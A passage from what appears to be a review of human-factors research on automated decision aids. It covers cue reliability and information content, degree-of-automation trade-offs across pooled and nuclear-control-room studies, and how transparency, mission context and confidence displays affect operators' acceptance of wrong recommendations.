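where *H*(*r*) = −*r* log₂*r* − (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*) is the uncertainty about whether the cue is right. The final term is the uncertainty that remains about the true answer when the cue is wrong. With two answers that term disappears, because knowing that "fire" is wrong is enough to know that "no fire" is right.

| Reliability | Average looks with a location cue | Information in a location cue, 20 objects (bits) | Information in a two-choice cue (bits) |
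|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 70% | 4.0 | 2.17 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 3.43 | 0.53 |

In this example, a location cue that is right 50 percent of the time carries more information than a perfect two-choice cue, which carries only one bit. A location cue needs to be right only 32 percent of the time to carry as much information as a two-choice cue that is right 90 percent of the time. Comparing the two cues at equal reliability is therefore not a fair comparison.

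How much an aid helps depends on whether its information concerns the part of the task that people find hard, as well as on how much information it gives. If participants had to find the target before they could fire, a recommendation to fire would have saved them no searching, however accurate it was. That could explain why the "fire" and "no fire" cues helped little even at 90 percent accuracy.

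The cues also differ in how easy they are to check. One look at the marked object is enough to check a location cue. Checking "fire" means finding the target first, which takes as long as the task itself. In the 20-object example, a wrong location cue adds only half a look on average compared with having no cue, while a right one saves 9.5. The break-even reliability is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 9.5), or 5 percent, which is the accuracy of pointing at random, so a cue like this is worth following almost regardless of its reliability.

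The combination may have performed poorly at 50 percent reliability for at least two reasons. The recommendation carried no information at that level, so it could only mislead participants or distract them from a useful location cue. Pairing the cues may also have made it more likely that at least one was wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 percent of trials at 90 percent reliability, 49 percent at 70 and 25 percent at 50. If they always failed together, participants would instead have seen two wrong cues that seemed to support each other. An experimenter could separate these explanations by controlling which cue fails on each trial.

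### Why the low-reliability results differ

By the same arithmetic, the 60 percent aid in the targeting task was much more informative than its percentage suggests, even if people could often do better without it. A recommendation that picks the right pair out of 18 on 60 percent of trials is right nearly eleven times as often as a random pick. If all pairs are equally likely, and wrong recommendations are spread evenly over the other 17, it carries about 1.6 bits of information, compared with about 0.03 for a two-choice alarm that is right 60 percent of the time. The targeting aid was a form of decision automation, so decision aids are not always less informative than information aids.

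The experiments also had different low points and gave people different evidence to check the aid against.

| Task | Lowest reliability tested | Evidence for checking the aid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | 60% | Map showing all the units | Smaller contrast between the two forms than at 80% |
| Icing | 70% (the only level) | Shaking, airspeed and the feel of the controls | Inaccurate aids worse than no aid, especially commands |
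| Visual search | 50% | The object at the marked location | Location cues still helpful; two-choice cues of little use |

The targeting and search results seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. The targeting contrast concerns accuracy on trials where the aid was wrong. The search result concerns whether a cue helped at a given reliability, and a cue can help overall even if it does slight harm whenever it is wrong, as in the 20-object example. The search experiment therefore doesn't show that information automation protected people from wrong cues better at 50 percent reliability than it did at 60 percent in the targeting task.

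Access to the raw data probably explains more. A searcher who finds nothing at the marked location knows at once that the cue was wrong and can keep searching. A participant with a wrong distance in the targeting list gets no such signal, which may be why the list lost much of its advantage at 60 percent reliability. The pilots were even worse off, because the evidence about which surface had iced was ambiguous and partly out of sight.

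People may also pay less attention to a poor aid. In *Automated decision aids*, participants judged whether aircraft were on conflicting paths, with an aid that was 75 or 95 percent reliable. The less reliable aid had smaller effects on their choices and response times, and they trusted it less. The researchers fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. The results indicated that participants mostly treated the less reliable aid's answer as advice and did not add it directly to the evidence they were gathering. This fits the suggestion that participants in the targeting task came closer to ignoring the 60 percent aid.

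The icing result limits that explanation. Pilots who received inaccurate information from a 70 percent reliable aid stalled almost nine times out of ten, so they had not learned to disregard it. Disregarding an aid is easy when people can do the task without it, but harder when they have no confident answer of their own. In the 2012 version of the targeting task, people could mostly manage without the aid, as their manual accuracy was above 80 percent.

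Time pressure works in the same direction, though none of these comparisons isolates it. On an approach, the aircraft keeps descending while the pilot decides, so checking leaves less time to recover. In *Automated decision aids*, people who gave the right answer despite wrong advice took longer than they did on matching trials without an aid. Such a delay doesn't affect the result in a laboratory task that scores only accuracy, but in a stall it could make a correct decision come too late.

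Unlike the targeting participant, the pilot can also learn from what the aircraft does next. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, use whether pilots reversed their first response when it failed as a separate measure of performance. An operator who can try a response, watch the result and change it may tolerate a less reliable recommendation, provided the first error is not fatal. An order to fire usually cannot be corrected in this way, so the operator has to check the recommendation before deciding. At that point, an air-defence crew tracking an aircraft visible only on radar may have as little evidence as the pilot has about the tail.

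## Checking the result against pooled studies and complex work

An experiment with 18 or 27 participants can easily miss a real effect or exaggerate it. Pooling many experiments reduces that risk, but the aids they test do different jobs, such as diagnosing faults or steering a robotic arm. Researchers therefore need a common scale to compare them, and they usually use degree of automation, which is how much of the task the machine does.

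In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey used this scale to pool 18 experiments and look for the "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes the effect as a trade-off in which more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails.

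Decision automation is a higher degree of automation than information automation, so the targeting result looks like one case of this effect. If the effect holds across many tasks, a designer has more reason to expect it in a new one.

### Ranking aids by degree of automation

Onnasch and her co-authors rated an aid as having a higher degree of automation if, other things being equal, it had more authority at the same stage, worked at a later stage, or did both. In the artillery task, showing only the best pair comes above showing a ranked list, because both select a decision but the first leaves the operator less to do. A ranked list comes above an unranked list of distances, because it works at a later stage.

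The rules can't rank two aids when one works at a later stage but a lower level than the other. Suppose one tool computes all 18 distances and marks the pairs that are in range, but recommends nothing. Another measures only the distances the operator asks for, then suggests a pair from among those. The first does more analysis, and the second goes further towards a decision. To rank them, a designer would have to know how much analysis is equivalent to one step of selection, and nobody has a scale for that. None of the 18 experiments compared aids like these, but a buyer choosing between two real products might have to.

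Ranking levels of automation is harder still for a whole workplace. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, revisited a 1998 nuclear simulator study in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios by level of automation. They tried to reproduce those classifications from records of how often and how long the plant's automatic devices had been active, and how much the operators had done by hand. Different formulas gave different answers, and the two researchers could justify almost any classification of a scenario.

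Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a US aviation working group on a similar experience at several airlines, which began with fixed levels of automation in their policies and later dropped them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle separately and in different combinations, which don't fall into a single order from least to most automated. Degree of automation is therefore most useful for comparing versions of one aid that do the same job, as in the targeting experiment.

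### Results from 18 experiments

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her co-authors used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. They then ranked the same conditions by performance, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau (τ), which compares the conditions two at a time. A pair agrees if the condition with more automation also has the higher score, and disagrees if it has the lower one. When no two conditions have the same degree of automation,

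τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(all pairs × pairs not tied on performance).

The result runs from −1 to +1. Suppose people do significantly better with the most automated of three aids than with the other two, which tie. Two pairs agree and one is tied, so τ is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. Averaging across experiments gave these results:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
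| Main task, after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next.

The benefit of working automation is the best supported of these results. Twelve of the 16 experiments found better performance with more automation, and only one found worse. The drawbacks are less certain. Onnasch and her co-authors used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. On the more common two-tailed test, the *p* values for breakdowns and situation awareness would be about 0.06 and 0.10, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall in workload was not significant even on a one-tailed test.

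Because τ records only order, it can't supply the gain and loss that the break-even formula needs. A drop of 2 percentage points and a drop of 40 count the same if both are significant.

A negative τ can also come entirely from the difference between having an aid and having none. In the capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, τ for situation awareness was −0.71. With four conditions, τ takes that value when the unaided group does best and the three aids tie. This pattern matches the errors on the final fault, which were rare without an aid and about equally common with all three. The score is evidence that the aids misled people, but not that the more automated ones misled them more.

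How failure is measured matters even more when choosing between information and recommendations. In the pooled analysis, a breakdown meant the automation stopped working altogether and the operator had to take over by hand, so the operator got no advice rather than wrong advice. Onnasch and her co-authors counted errors from following wrong advice under situation awareness, together with questionnaires and several other kinds of error.

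The pooled studies included the targeting, aircraft-identification and icing experiments, but these three contributed only to the result for working automation. The results for breakdowns and situation awareness therefore leave out the harm from wrong recommendations that the three experiments found. Those results come from other tasks and mostly from another kind of failure.

### A boundary between analysis and choice

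Onnasch and her co-authors also looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. They found one candidate, the step from analysing information to selecting an action. Six of the 18 experiments compared aids on both sides of that boundary. In those six, the average τ was +0.68 with working automation and −0.90 after a breakdown. (The six published values for working automation actually average 0.74.)

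Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the τ of −0.90 is weaker support for stopping an aid short of recommendations than it looks. Those two experiments scored −0.82 and −1. One was the capsule experiment, and the other, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey in 2011, came from the same research group. The evidence that performance suffers especially once an aid makes recommendations is also limited because the pattern was found by searching the data after the main analysis.

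Those two experiments also account for much of the overall result for breakdowns. The average τ for the other seven is −0.17, which is not significantly different from zero.

A boundary at this point has a plausible explanation. People remember material better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it. Onnasch and her co-authors suggest that choosing actions similarly keeps operators aware of the state of the system, so they are better prepared to take over. This would explain why operators have trouble taking over, but not why they readily accept wrong answers. Having to compare the options might protect against both problems, but evidence that it helps with one does not show that it helps with the other.

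The pooled results also did not support the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best. Each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk, so Onnasch and her co-authors found no degree below which the benefits came without added risk. They advised only that operators keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where taking over from failed automation is a serious concern.

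The pooled analysis showed no sign that the trade-off depended on participants' expertise, the number of tasks they had or the look of the display, but 18 experiments are too few to rule out such differences. None of the experiments exposed participants to automation failures during training. In the capsule task, people who had seen one early failure were much less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis, so the pooled estimates may overstate the risk for a crew that trains with failures.

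### The objection from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning think these results may not apply to professionals doing complex work. They argue that the four experiments with non-student participants gave little support to the trade-off. Pilots in the icing experiment did better with more automation when it was accurate. Onnasch and her co-authors scored Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers at zero on all six of their measures. However, the controllers performed better with the aid than without it in normal situations, and the study did not measure situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell found no effect on performance or situation awareness among military personnel. Calhoun and colleagues, who also tested military personnel, found that routine performance was worse with more automation, the opposite of the predicted benefit.

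These four are also weak evidence against the trade-off. Calhoun and colleagues had six participants, Cummings and Mitchell had three at each level of automation, and Metzger and Parasuraman had 20 controllers. In all three studies, people tended to do worse with more automation or with an unreliable aid, but the differences were not significant. Samples this small would miss most moderate effects.

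Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes from nuclear simulators. In two experiments from 2002, operators followed plant procedures using software that automated the procedures to different degrees. In the first, routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, and the degree of automation had no effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. Judging from the statistics, this experiment had at most about 13 participants. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, they worked alone and didn't have to use the software. The slides describe them as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another.

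The second, more important experiment is reported in Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, while workload and how well crews handled failures were unaffected. Both findings go against the lumberjack effect.

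Wickens and colleagues reply that the plant failed in these scenarios rather than the software. The software guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve in that system failed to close. An aid that works correctly during a plant fault could well help people deal with the fault. The scenarios were therefore like trials in the targeting experiment where the problem was difficult but the advice was correct.

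Jamieson and Skraaning's accounts of what the experiment measured are inconsistent. In both their 2018 summaries, they listed the crews' task performance as routine performance and left the column for failures empty. In the 2020 paper, they treated it as failure performance, and Wickens and colleagues quote them as saying that the study had no routine measure. Without both measures, a study can't show whether better routine performance comes with worse performance during failures.

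The measure of situation awareness is also open to question. After each scenario, operators judged how important various plant readings were. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. Taking over from failed automation requires knowing the actual state of the plant.

The operators' ratings supported the lumberjack effect. As automation increased, they reported more difficulty carrying out the procedures and worse cooperation with the automation. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the rise in situation awareness as a large effect, with an effect size of 0.30, where 1 would mean that the degree of automation explained all the relevant variation. That figure comes from a test for a steady rise across the four conditions. The overall test (*F*(3, 63) = 2.68) implies only about 0.11. Measured that way,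 the effects on difficulty and cooperation were larger, at 0.20 and 0.41. Ratings can be wrong, but it is hard to justify giving the less direct measure of awareness more weight than the operators' reports of losing touch with the procedure.

Wickens and colleagues also suspect that the study was too small. With eight crews, a comparison of two versions of the software would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. It would detect a difference of half a standard deviation less than a quarter of the time. The lack of a significant effect on performance is therefore only weak evidence against a moderate effect.

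In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. They have a good case that the pooled result can't safely be used to predict how professional crews will perform, because so little of the evidence comes from such crews. But their experiment doesn't show that professionals are protected from wrong recommendations. Wickens and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether the effect applies to complex work.

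The icing experiment is better evidence about wrong recommendations than either nuclear study, because its pilots received inaccurate commands. Jamieson and Skraaning include it in their list of complex-work studies but, like the pooled analysis, show only its result for working automation. One experiment with 27 pilots can't establish how professionals in general respond to wrong advice, but it shows that such advice can mislead experienced people.

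In their most exploratory study, Jamieson and Skraaning looked directly for loss of control. In 2009, crews supervised automation that took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the performance data for moments when operators seemed to have lost track of events, and identified 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. This suggests that highly automated control does not inevitably leave professionals unable to respond, but because the study tested only high automation, it can't show whether less would have been better.

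### Missed conflicts in air traffic control

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more recent experiment on what happens when automation misses something. In it, 204 students managed simulated air traffic. They had to accept aircraft into their sector, hand them on as they left, and prevent conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that would come within 5 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude.

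Half the students had an aid that highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. These students had to judge whether each pair would come too close and, if so, send one aircraft higher. The other half had an aid that found conflicts and changed an aircraft's altitude by itself. The three half-hour sessions included 30 conflicts in total. Both aids handled the same 24 and missed the same six, which the students had to find and resolve themselves.

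Students with the highlighting aid resolved the missed conflicts 12.1 seconds faster on average, a moderate effect (0.46 standard deviations). An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many missed conflicts they resolved.

This fits the earlier finding by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues that missing advice mainly slows people down. It is only indirect evidence about recommendations, because one aid provided information and the other acted, and neither suggested an action for the student to accept or reject. When an aid missed a conflict, the student also had no wrong answer to reject.

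Practice may explain the faster responses. Throughout the sessions, the students with the highlighting aid had to assess every highlighted pair and resolve conflicts themselves, while those with the other aid rarely had to intervene. The highlighting group may also have been more willing to intervene in general. They more often tried to separate aircraft that would have passed safely, and this difference in false alarms (0.63 standard deviations) was larger than the difference in speed. Someone who acts on weaker evidence will catch real conflicts sooner and raise more false alarms, even without understanding the traffic any better.

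The false alarms may have come partly from the highlights. Besides conflicts, the aid highlighted 18 near misses, pairs that came close but stayed far enough apart. These pairs were at the same altitude and converging, so the aid gave correct information about 42 of the 48 conflicts and near misses (88 percent). But only 24 of those 42 highlights (57 percent) marked a real conflict. Griffiths and colleagues told students that a highlight did not guarantee a conflict, but anyone who treated it as a warning would have intervened too often. The 80 percent reliability they give for both aids counts only the conflicts.

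They also checked whether students' ratings of their own state, taken every three minutes, predicted missed conflicts. Students were less likely to catch a conflict when they had rated their workload or fatigue above their own average, and more likely when they had rated their trust in the automation above their own average. None of these links differed reliably between the two aids. The link with trust is surprising, since one might expect people who trust an aid more to check it less, and an earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues linked higher trust to slower responses. A supervisor would therefore learn little from a trust rating about whether an operator is ready to take over.

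Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well students handled the conflicts that the automation dealt with, so their data can't show whether the aid that acted by itself led to better overall performance despite slower responses to its misses.

### Other comparisons of lower and higher automation

In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, Li and colleagues (2014) had 36 people steer a simulated robotic arm with automation that recommended camera views and helped control the arm's path. At later stages of automation, performance improved and workload fell, but people did much worse when the automation failed. Li and colleagues recommend a medium stage as a compromise, but the pooled analysis, which included this experiment, casts doubt on that as a general rule.

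In 2019, Tatasciore and colleagues reported a result less favourable to information automation. Students tracked vessels in a simulated submarine control room with an aid that gathered and analysed information, an aid that recommended decisions, or no aid. Students with the recommending aid performed better and had a lower workload than those with the information aid. Late in the task the automation either stopped working or gave incorrect advice, and students with the recommending aid coped with both. Their situation awareness and their ability to take over manually were no worse than with the information aid.

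This comparison is closer to the choice between information and recommendations than the air traffic experiment is, and its result conflicts with that of the targeting experiment. The students met incorrect advice only late in the session, so the experiment is weaker evidence about an aid that is wrong on one trial in five. It does show that an operator given a recommendation can still notice when it is wrong. The results most likely differ because a submarine operator can check the advice by watching a vessel's track develop over several minutes, while participants in the targeting task had to choose a pair quickly from a map.

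Few experiments vary both the degree of automation and its reliability, though designers need such experiments to know whether the better form of support changes with reliability. *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025) varied both. Forty-five people did four tasks at once, including keeping a moving target centred. Each person worked for six minutes at each of five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automated. The automation was 50, 70 or 99 percent reliable, depending on the participant's group.

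Tracking performance improved with both the level of automation and its reliability. The two did not interact significantly, so there was no sign that more automation became a disadvantage when reliability was low. Participants' ratings of their situation awareness also rose with the level of automation, contrary to the pooled result. But when the automation kept failing, participants said they would have preferred a lower level.

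With about 15 people at each level of reliability, the experiment could have missed a moderate interaction. The automation also failed differently than in the targeting task. Only the tracking automation failed, and participants saw a signal on the screen when it did. They lost its help but had no wrong advice to follow.

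## Adding evidence and confidence to a recommendation

Operators sometimes need a recommendation because they have too little time, or too much other work, to decide from information alone. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports that in time-critical medicine, an AI summary of the available information did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy, but a summary with a recommendation improved participants' decisions compared with no AI. The recommendations often helped by challenging a first decision that participants had made with limited information.

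A designer who keeps the recommendation can still add something that makes its errors easier to catch. The table applies four such additions to the earlier example, in which the software has A3 in the wrong place and recommends "E2-A5" when the right answer is E2-A3. (The 12 minutes and the 60 percent are invented.)

| Addition | What the operator sees | Step of over-reliance it should interrupt | Main cost |
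|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind the advice | "E2-A5", with distances of 10 km for A5 and 18 km for A3 | Accepting advice without looking at the data | Reading time on every case |
| Mission context | "E2-A5", with a note that A3's position is 12 minutes old | Assuming this case is like the earlier successes | Reading time, and knowing what the context implies |
| Confidence in each case | "E2-A5, 60 percent" | Trusting every recommendation equally | Little reading, but more checking when confidence is low |
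| Judging first | The map alone, then "E2-A5" | Having no independent answer to compare with the advice | A full manual decision on every case |

Showing the distances would not help in this case. The software calculated them from the wrong position, so they support its advice.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that get people to consider the evidence for themselves from remedies that help them understand the AI and how reliable it is. Having operators judge before they see the aid's recommendation is an example of the first, and stating the aid's confidence is an example of the second. Displaying the data can do either, depending on whether operators use it to work out their own answer or to inspect the aid's.

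### Showing the data behind the advice

Transparency is the extent to which an aid shows what it is doing, why, and with what uncertainty. Several experiments on transparency use the same task, in which participants choose between two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them, and the weight given to each factor varies between missions. Hazards on a vehicle's route, such as a thunderstorm, change its values on these factors. An aid recommends one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant either accepts it or chooses the other vehicle, Plan B.

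Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people an aid that was either 65 or 90 percent reliable. Each person did 120 missions of up to 60 seconds each. Half the participants had a medium display, which showed the aid's final score for each vehicle on each quality. The others had a full display, which also showed the hazards the aid had considered and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Suppose a storm adds 14 minutes to a journey but the aid adds only 10. The medium display shows only a total that is four minutes too low. The full display also shows the 10 minutes, which the participant can compare with the 14 on the map.

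| | Medium display | Full display | 65% reliable aid | 90% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on correct-advice trials | 88% | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s | 17.2 s | 14.3 s |

The full display also lowered workload, from 57.6 to 53.0 on a 100-point scale. The full display helped most when the aid was less reliable. On trials where the advice was correct, people with the medium display did worse with the 65 percent reliable aid than with the 90 percent reliable one, but people with the full display did about equally well with both.

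The full display did not clearly help people reject wrong advice. When the 90 percent aid was wrong, people rejected its advice 65 percent of the time with the full display and 67 percent with the medium one. When the 65 percent aid was wrong, people with the full display rejected its advice 76 percent of the time. They had all the information they needed to find the 90 percent aid's errors, but seem to have looked at it less carefully. Gegoff and colleagues did not track eye movements, so they can't rule out that people looked at the display and misunderstood it. The difference between 76 and 65 percent is also uncertain, because the 90 percent aid gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations.

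When the aid's advice was correct, part of the gain from 88 to 94 percent with the full display may not reflect better choices of vehicle. To count as correct on those trials, participants had to choose the right vehicle and also say whether the aid's information was accurate. The information could be inaccurate even when the advice was correct, because some errors were too small to change which vehicle was better. The full display made it easier to judge the information's accuracy.

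A later experiment scored only the choice of vehicle and still found a gain. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a 75 percent reliable aid and a 25-second limit. Each student used both a full display and a minimal one, which showed only how much weight the aid gave to each quality.

| | Minimal display | Full display |
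|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, correct-advice trials | 86% | 91% |
| Accuracy, wrong-advice trials | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload out of 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025) point out in *Correction* that the original article swapped the first two figures. Overall accuracy rose from 82.5 to 86.5 percent, and nearly all of the gain came from trials where the advice was right. In both experiments, transparency made people more willing to accept good advice but did little to stop them accepting bad advice.

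A written explanation had even less effect in a task closer to air defence. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people watched six ships on a simple radar-like screen. One ship was hostile and either hunted or shadowed the participant's ship. Participants moved their own ship step by step to see which ships responded. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect, and half the participants also saw a sentence giving the reason, such as how many of the last 15 moves the ship had spent shadowing them.

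The aid raised people's accuracy from about 50 to 75 percent, still well below the aid's own 87 percent. Adding the explanation did not significantly change accuracy or the number of moves people made before deciding. People agreed with wrong advice 74 percent of the time with the explanation and 68 percent without it, also not a significant difference. They seemed to read the explanatory sentence, since they paused 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before.

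The results probably differed partly because the sentence was hard to check. To test a claim about the last 15 moves, a participant had to remember them, whereas the vehicle display showed each of the aid's figures on the same screen as the correct one. *From Text to Trust* (2025) also found no benefit from adding text when people used an AI recommendation to predict incomes and reoffending. Analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy, their acceptance of wrong advice or their rejection of correct advice.

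### Why evidence beside advice is not information automation

A recommendation shown with its evidence may offer less protection than an information display, even though it contains all the same information, because the operator can still enter the recommended answer without reading the evidence. An operator who does read it is likely to ask whether it fits the recommendation "E2-A5", which is easier than working out which of the 18 pairs is best. The recommendation may also change what people see. In the space-capsule experiment, participants remembered the normal gas flow that a wrong diagnosis implied.

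*Deciphering Automation Transparency* found that people read the information only slightly more closely when they had no recommendation. Besides choosing a vehicle, participants judged whether the information was accurate, and they were right 94 percent of the time without a recommendation and 93 percent with one.

The recommendation also helped. With extra information, people chose the right vehicle on 91 percent of missions when they had a recommendation and on 86 percent when they did not. The researchers had expected the opposite, that information would help more when it came alone. These figures include the 17.5 percent of missions on which the recommendation was wrong.

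The extra information took time to use. People took an average of 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision without it, 19.9 seconds with a medium amount and 15.7 seconds with the full amount. The full display therefore had a speed advantage only over the medium one.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, found a larger benefit from leaving the recommendation out. People judged whether statements were accurate with different kinds of help from an AI assistant, in cases where the AI's confidence in its verdict was fairly low. Showing them only the evidence the AI had found, alongside search results, improved their accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong. No other form of help achieved both. However, the evidence may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. If so, the result is weak evidence about aids whose data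 is wrong.

Adding reasons to wrong AI suggestions did not stop them from causing errors in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested tutors and online participants on tutoring decisions. Both groups made more errors with wrong suggestions than with none, whether the AI gave a bare label, a label with written reasons or highlighted text. Expertise helped, but with the bare label tutors were still wrong on 66 percent of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with about 76 percent for online participants.

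A designer who wants operators to read the evidence without a recommendation therefore has to remove the recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes one way to do this, which Miller proposed in 2023 as "evaluative AI". The system gives evidence for and against each option and recommends none. As long as it doesn't mark any option as better, it is information automation, and the operator again has to compare the options.

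### Showing the mission context

Context here means the conditions that affect whether a recommendation is likely to be right, such as the age of the data behind it. Context can expose errors that a display of the aid's own data would repeat. For example, even when A3's position is wrong, the time of its last position report may still be correct.

In the main test, Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014, *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*) had 17 people quickly reassign surveillance aircraft and other sensors to new tasks. People planned the new routes by hand, with a decision aid, or with a decision aid that also displayed contextual information. The aids were 80 percent reliable, and task demand was either low or high. The experimenters measured how well the sensors covered what they needed to observe and how long people took to replan.

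Coverage was significantly better with correct automation than by hand. Performance suffered when the automation was wrong, but adding context partly reduced the loss. Few other results show an addition to a recommendation helping specifically when the advice was wrong, and this task is close to command and control. With 17 participants, the experiment is better evidence that context can help than of how much it helps. The condition with context also included the recommendation, so the experiment does not show whether context alone would have worked better.

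In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, people searched an overhead image for a target. They could first ask either an automated assistant or a human commander for an arrow pointing towards it. The commander was always right but took five seconds. A context display, simple enough to read quickly, showed how many sensors the automation was using, how old its data was, or both, as text or as a graphic.

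In this task, an operator can use context to judge when to wait for the commander. Suppose a wrong arrow makes the operator search the wrong place for 20 seconds. Using the automation then loses (1 − *r*) × 20 seconds on average, which is less than the five-second wait for the commander only if *r* is above 75 percent. An operator who knows only that the automation is 80 percent reliable overall would always use it. But if it is right 95 percent of the time with fresh data and 50 percent with old data, the operator should wait for the commander whenever the data is old.

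The display is useful only if the operator knows, or learns, how quickly each kind of information goes out of date. An age of 12 minutes is alarming for a report on a moving truck but unimportant for one on a bridge. If the designers know how much age matters, they can convert it into a level of confidence in advance and display that instead.

### Stating confidence case by case

The strongest evidence for confidence displays comes from the icing simulator. McGuirl and Sarter had two groups of 15 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each with an aid for detecting and handling ice. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other saw continual updates of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls, was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

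Tatasciore and her co-authors tested whether stating the aid's confidence helped people in the vehicle task and found no overall benefit. For half of their 131 students, each recommendation came with the words "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The students knew that these meant a 90 or 60 percent chance of being right, and the aid was right at those rates.

| | Accuracy, correct advice | Accuracy, wrong advice | Time for a correct decision |
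|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 88% | 73% | 11.3 s |
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 12.0 s |
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 10.3 s |

The students agreed with the advice more often and decided faster when the label showed high confidence, which helped when the advice was right and hurt when it was wrong. But overall accuracy was about 84 percent without the labels and 85 percent with them, and average workload did not change significantly.

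Showing the aid's confidence could have helped only a little in this experiment. Students were about 83 percent accurate in practice without the aid. By the signal detection method used earlier, an ideal user with that accuracy would gain only about 1.6 percentage points from knowing which recommendations were 90 percent likely to be right and which were 60 percent likely. That user would be right on only about 42 percent of trials where highly confident advice was wrong. Students were right on 64 percent of those trials, so their errors there aren't evidence that they trusted the confidence label too much.

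The icing display gave pilots much more information they could act on. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the aid was right 89 percent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 percent of the time when it was low. If there were only two possible responses, doing the opposite of low-confidence advice would have been right 75 percent of the time. If both confidence levels were also equally common, a pilot who always followed the aid would be right 57 percent of the time, and one who reversed its low-confidence advice would be right 82 percent of the time. Some pilots did always reject low-confidence advice, and they were wrong whenever that advice was correct.

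The vehicle task may be the more realistic case, because few designers would release an aid whose low-confidence advice is usually wrong. Showing the aid's confidence may help more when people are busy. Tatasciore and colleagues note that alarms with graded warnings improved performance in experiments where participants had a second task, and suggest that people with less time to verify advice may rely more on such cues. Confidence information could therefore be useful in a command post, but their own experiment had only one task.

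Showing the aid's confidence also did not help in the second of two ship-navigation experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). The 56 students had to turn left or right to avoid another ship. An aid recommended a direction 16 seconds into each trial, and the students then had eight seconds to pause and make a manoeuvre. Half of them also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage.

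| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right | Recommendations followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The confidence display did not significantly change how often students followed the aid, how much they trusted it or how safely they steered. Students who saw the display followed 61 percent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51 percent for the others, but this difference was not significant.

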